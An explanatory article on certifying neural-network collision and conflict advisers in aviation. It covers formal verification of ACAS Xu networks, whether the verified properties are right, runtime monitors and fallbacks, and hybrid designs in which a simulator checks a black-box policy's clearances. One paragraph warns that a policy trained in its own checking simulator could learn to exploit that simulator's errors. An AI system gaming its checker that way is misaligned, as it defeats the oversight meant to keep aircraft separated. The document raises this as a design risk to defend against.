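The horizontal table of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Formal verification can prove that such a network obeys a stated property for every input in a range, including untested inputs.

Property 3 in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verification tool, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

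$$\begin{aligned}&1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\\&v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960\\&\Longrightarrow\ \text{"clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score}\end{aligned}$$

Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* is the direction of the intruder and *ψ* is its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the property means that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is about a third of a mile away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft.

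The verifier searches for an input that meets the conditions but breaks the conclusion. Each network has 300 units that output zero for a negative input (off) and pass a positive one through unchanged (on). Once the verifier fixes which units are on and which are off, the remaining problem is linear algebra. There are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so the verifier calculates limits on each unit's input to rule most of them out. If it proves no counterexample exists, the property holds throughout the range. Reluplex proved property 3 for 42 networks in about eight hours in total.

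Verification has become much faster since then. In 2017, proving another property for 41 of the networks took more than four days, and attempts on four more networks ran out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The best tool settled 63% of 60 difficult problems about image classifiers.

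The verifiers can be wrong too. The fourth-place tool had 94 results in the competition's main track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check, which would also give a certifier much better evidence than a result of "verified" alone.

### Did anyone prove the right thing?

A correct proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked ten of the properties against the original tables, which the networks were supposed to imitate. Property 3 held in all five tables, but four others failed in at least one, including some that researchers had already proved on networks.

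Such a failure could mean that the table is faulty or the property is too strict. The Reluplex researchers faced this question when 35 networks violated a property about distant, slow intruders. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

The properties also cover only a small part of what the networks do. Boniol and colleagues found that five networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the states that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57–70% of those that needed one. A network can satisfy property 3 and still differ from the table in many dangerous encounters.

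Boniol and colleagues instead compressed the tables into decision diagrams that reproduce every advisory exactly. The resulting program has about 1.5 million lines of code. No controller or pilot could read it as an explanation, but engineers can check it exhaustively, so a system doesn't have to be readable to be verified.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep the network but add a small table of its known errors. In their best designs for two simplified collision avoidance systems, the network got at least 97% of entries right and the table corrected the rest. The combination guarantees the reference answer at every grid point they checked, but real aircraft can be between those points.

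These methods are hard to apply to the adviser that recommends level 340 for aircraft B. There is no complete table of correct clearances to compare it with, and it has far more inputs than the five in an ACAS Xu network. Separation also depends on what happens in the minutes after the clearance, so the proof would have to cover the aircraft's movements and the wind as well as the network. Engineers could also prove the wrong property if they make an error converting between ordinary units and the rescaled numbers that networks use, a gap that *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes.

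### Monitoring a black box in service

Developers can also leave the network unverified and limit what it can do, as in the runtime assurance that the FAA wants to research. *GURU* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches to a simpler, verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe region. The certifier then needs strong evidence about the decision module and the fallback, but less about the network.

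For a conflict adviser, one monitor could check that the traffic is within the operational design domain, and another could run each recommended clearance through a conflict probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third kind, which checks whether the network's internal representation contains the features its task requires. In air traffic control, such a monitor might detect that the network had received aircraft D's position but wasn't representing D as traffic. This would be valuable if it worked, but the paper proposes it for a camera-based landing system, not for air traffic control.

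The fallback is harder to design. If a monitor blocks the advice for aircraft A and B, they keep converging. The controller has to take over, perhaps without having thought about that pair until then. A certifier would need evidence that the monitor blocks bad advice and leaves the controller enough time to find another solution.

A statistical certificate could help define when the monitor should step in. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests testing a system to establish a limit on its failure rate under stated conditions, then using a monitor to trigger a fallback outside those conditions. Its example uses Hoeffding's inequality to establish a limit of one failure in a billion with 99% confidence. Even with no failures, that would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests. The more efficient rule for failure-free tests would require about 4.6 billion. With either method, the limit would apply only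 to the conditions tested.

Monitors also need maintenance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a change in operating conditions may be harmless in itself but still invalidate the calibration behind a monitor's threshold. New routes could do this to a conflict adviser's monitor, so approval would have to include a schedule for rechecking it.

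### A readable plan can still be wrong

A plan that leaves out aircraft D, or gives C the wrong speed, can be as easy to read as a correct one. The certifier therefore needs separate evidence that the adviser detects missing traffic. They also need to know how often and by how much the simulator is wrong when the controller has to commit to a clearance.

The display may also make people too confident. A safety assessment shouldn't count a readable plan as a reliable defence against bad advice until an experiment shows that controllers reject unsafe advice more often when they can see the plan.

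### Letting a black box propose and a simulation check

A developer could combine a black-box policy with a separate simulator. The policy proposes that B descend to level 340. The simulator tests that clearance the way Mallard tests its own plans. If the clearance fails, the system blocks it and the policy proposes another. If it passes, the controller sees the predicted paths, the closest distances and the aircraft included in the check.

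This would give a certifier checkable predictions without requiring a readable policy. The certifier could focus on the simulator and the rule for blocking advice, which engineers could write mostly as ordinary code. It might also make the learned component less critical, which matters because EASA limits how critical such components can be. That would depend on whether EASA accepted the checker as independent.

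A checker can stop far more unsafe clearances if its errors are independent of the policy's. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe clearance once in 1,000 times and the checker misses one unsafe clearance in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, an unsafe clearance gets through once in a million proposals. But if a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from errors in a wind forecast that both use, and the checker always misses those, an unsafe clearance gets through about once in 10,000 proposals, which is a hundred times as often, even though the policy's own error rate hasn't changed.

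A policy trained in the same simulator that checks it could also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Separate software teams wouldn't prevent this. The checker should use a different trajectory model where possible, and the developer should test how often the policy and the checker fail on the same cases. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry uses diverse designs to defend against faults that identical copies would share.

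The hybrid also has some of the same gaps as the black box. The simulation doesn't show why the policy chose the descent. The checker still has to cover conflicts that the policy misses and any later instructions that make the policy's advice safe, and the controller needs to see those instructions too.

### What each route would have to show

EASA already asks for evidence on data, performance and monitoring when a system contains a learned component. The more specific demands below follow from the technical problems, and no regulator seems to require them for a conflict adviser.

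| Route | What the developer would have to show | Main difficulty for a conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Readable lookahead, as in Mallard | The simulator is accurate enough, the strategies are sound, and the search finishes in time | Errors in the simulator make a wrong plan look right |
| Optimised table, as in ACAS X | The costs and encounter model are right, and the system performs well in simulation and live trials | A sector has too many possible states |
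| Formally verified network | The properties cover the important hazards, and the proofs apply to the software in use | Nobody has a complete list of properties, and large networks are hard to verify |
| Black box with a monitor | The monitor catches unsafe advice and missed conflicts early enough | The fallback may be a controller who has little time |
| Black box with a separate simulation | The simulation is accurate, rarely shares errors with the policy, and covers any later instructions | Both may depend on the same radar and wind data |
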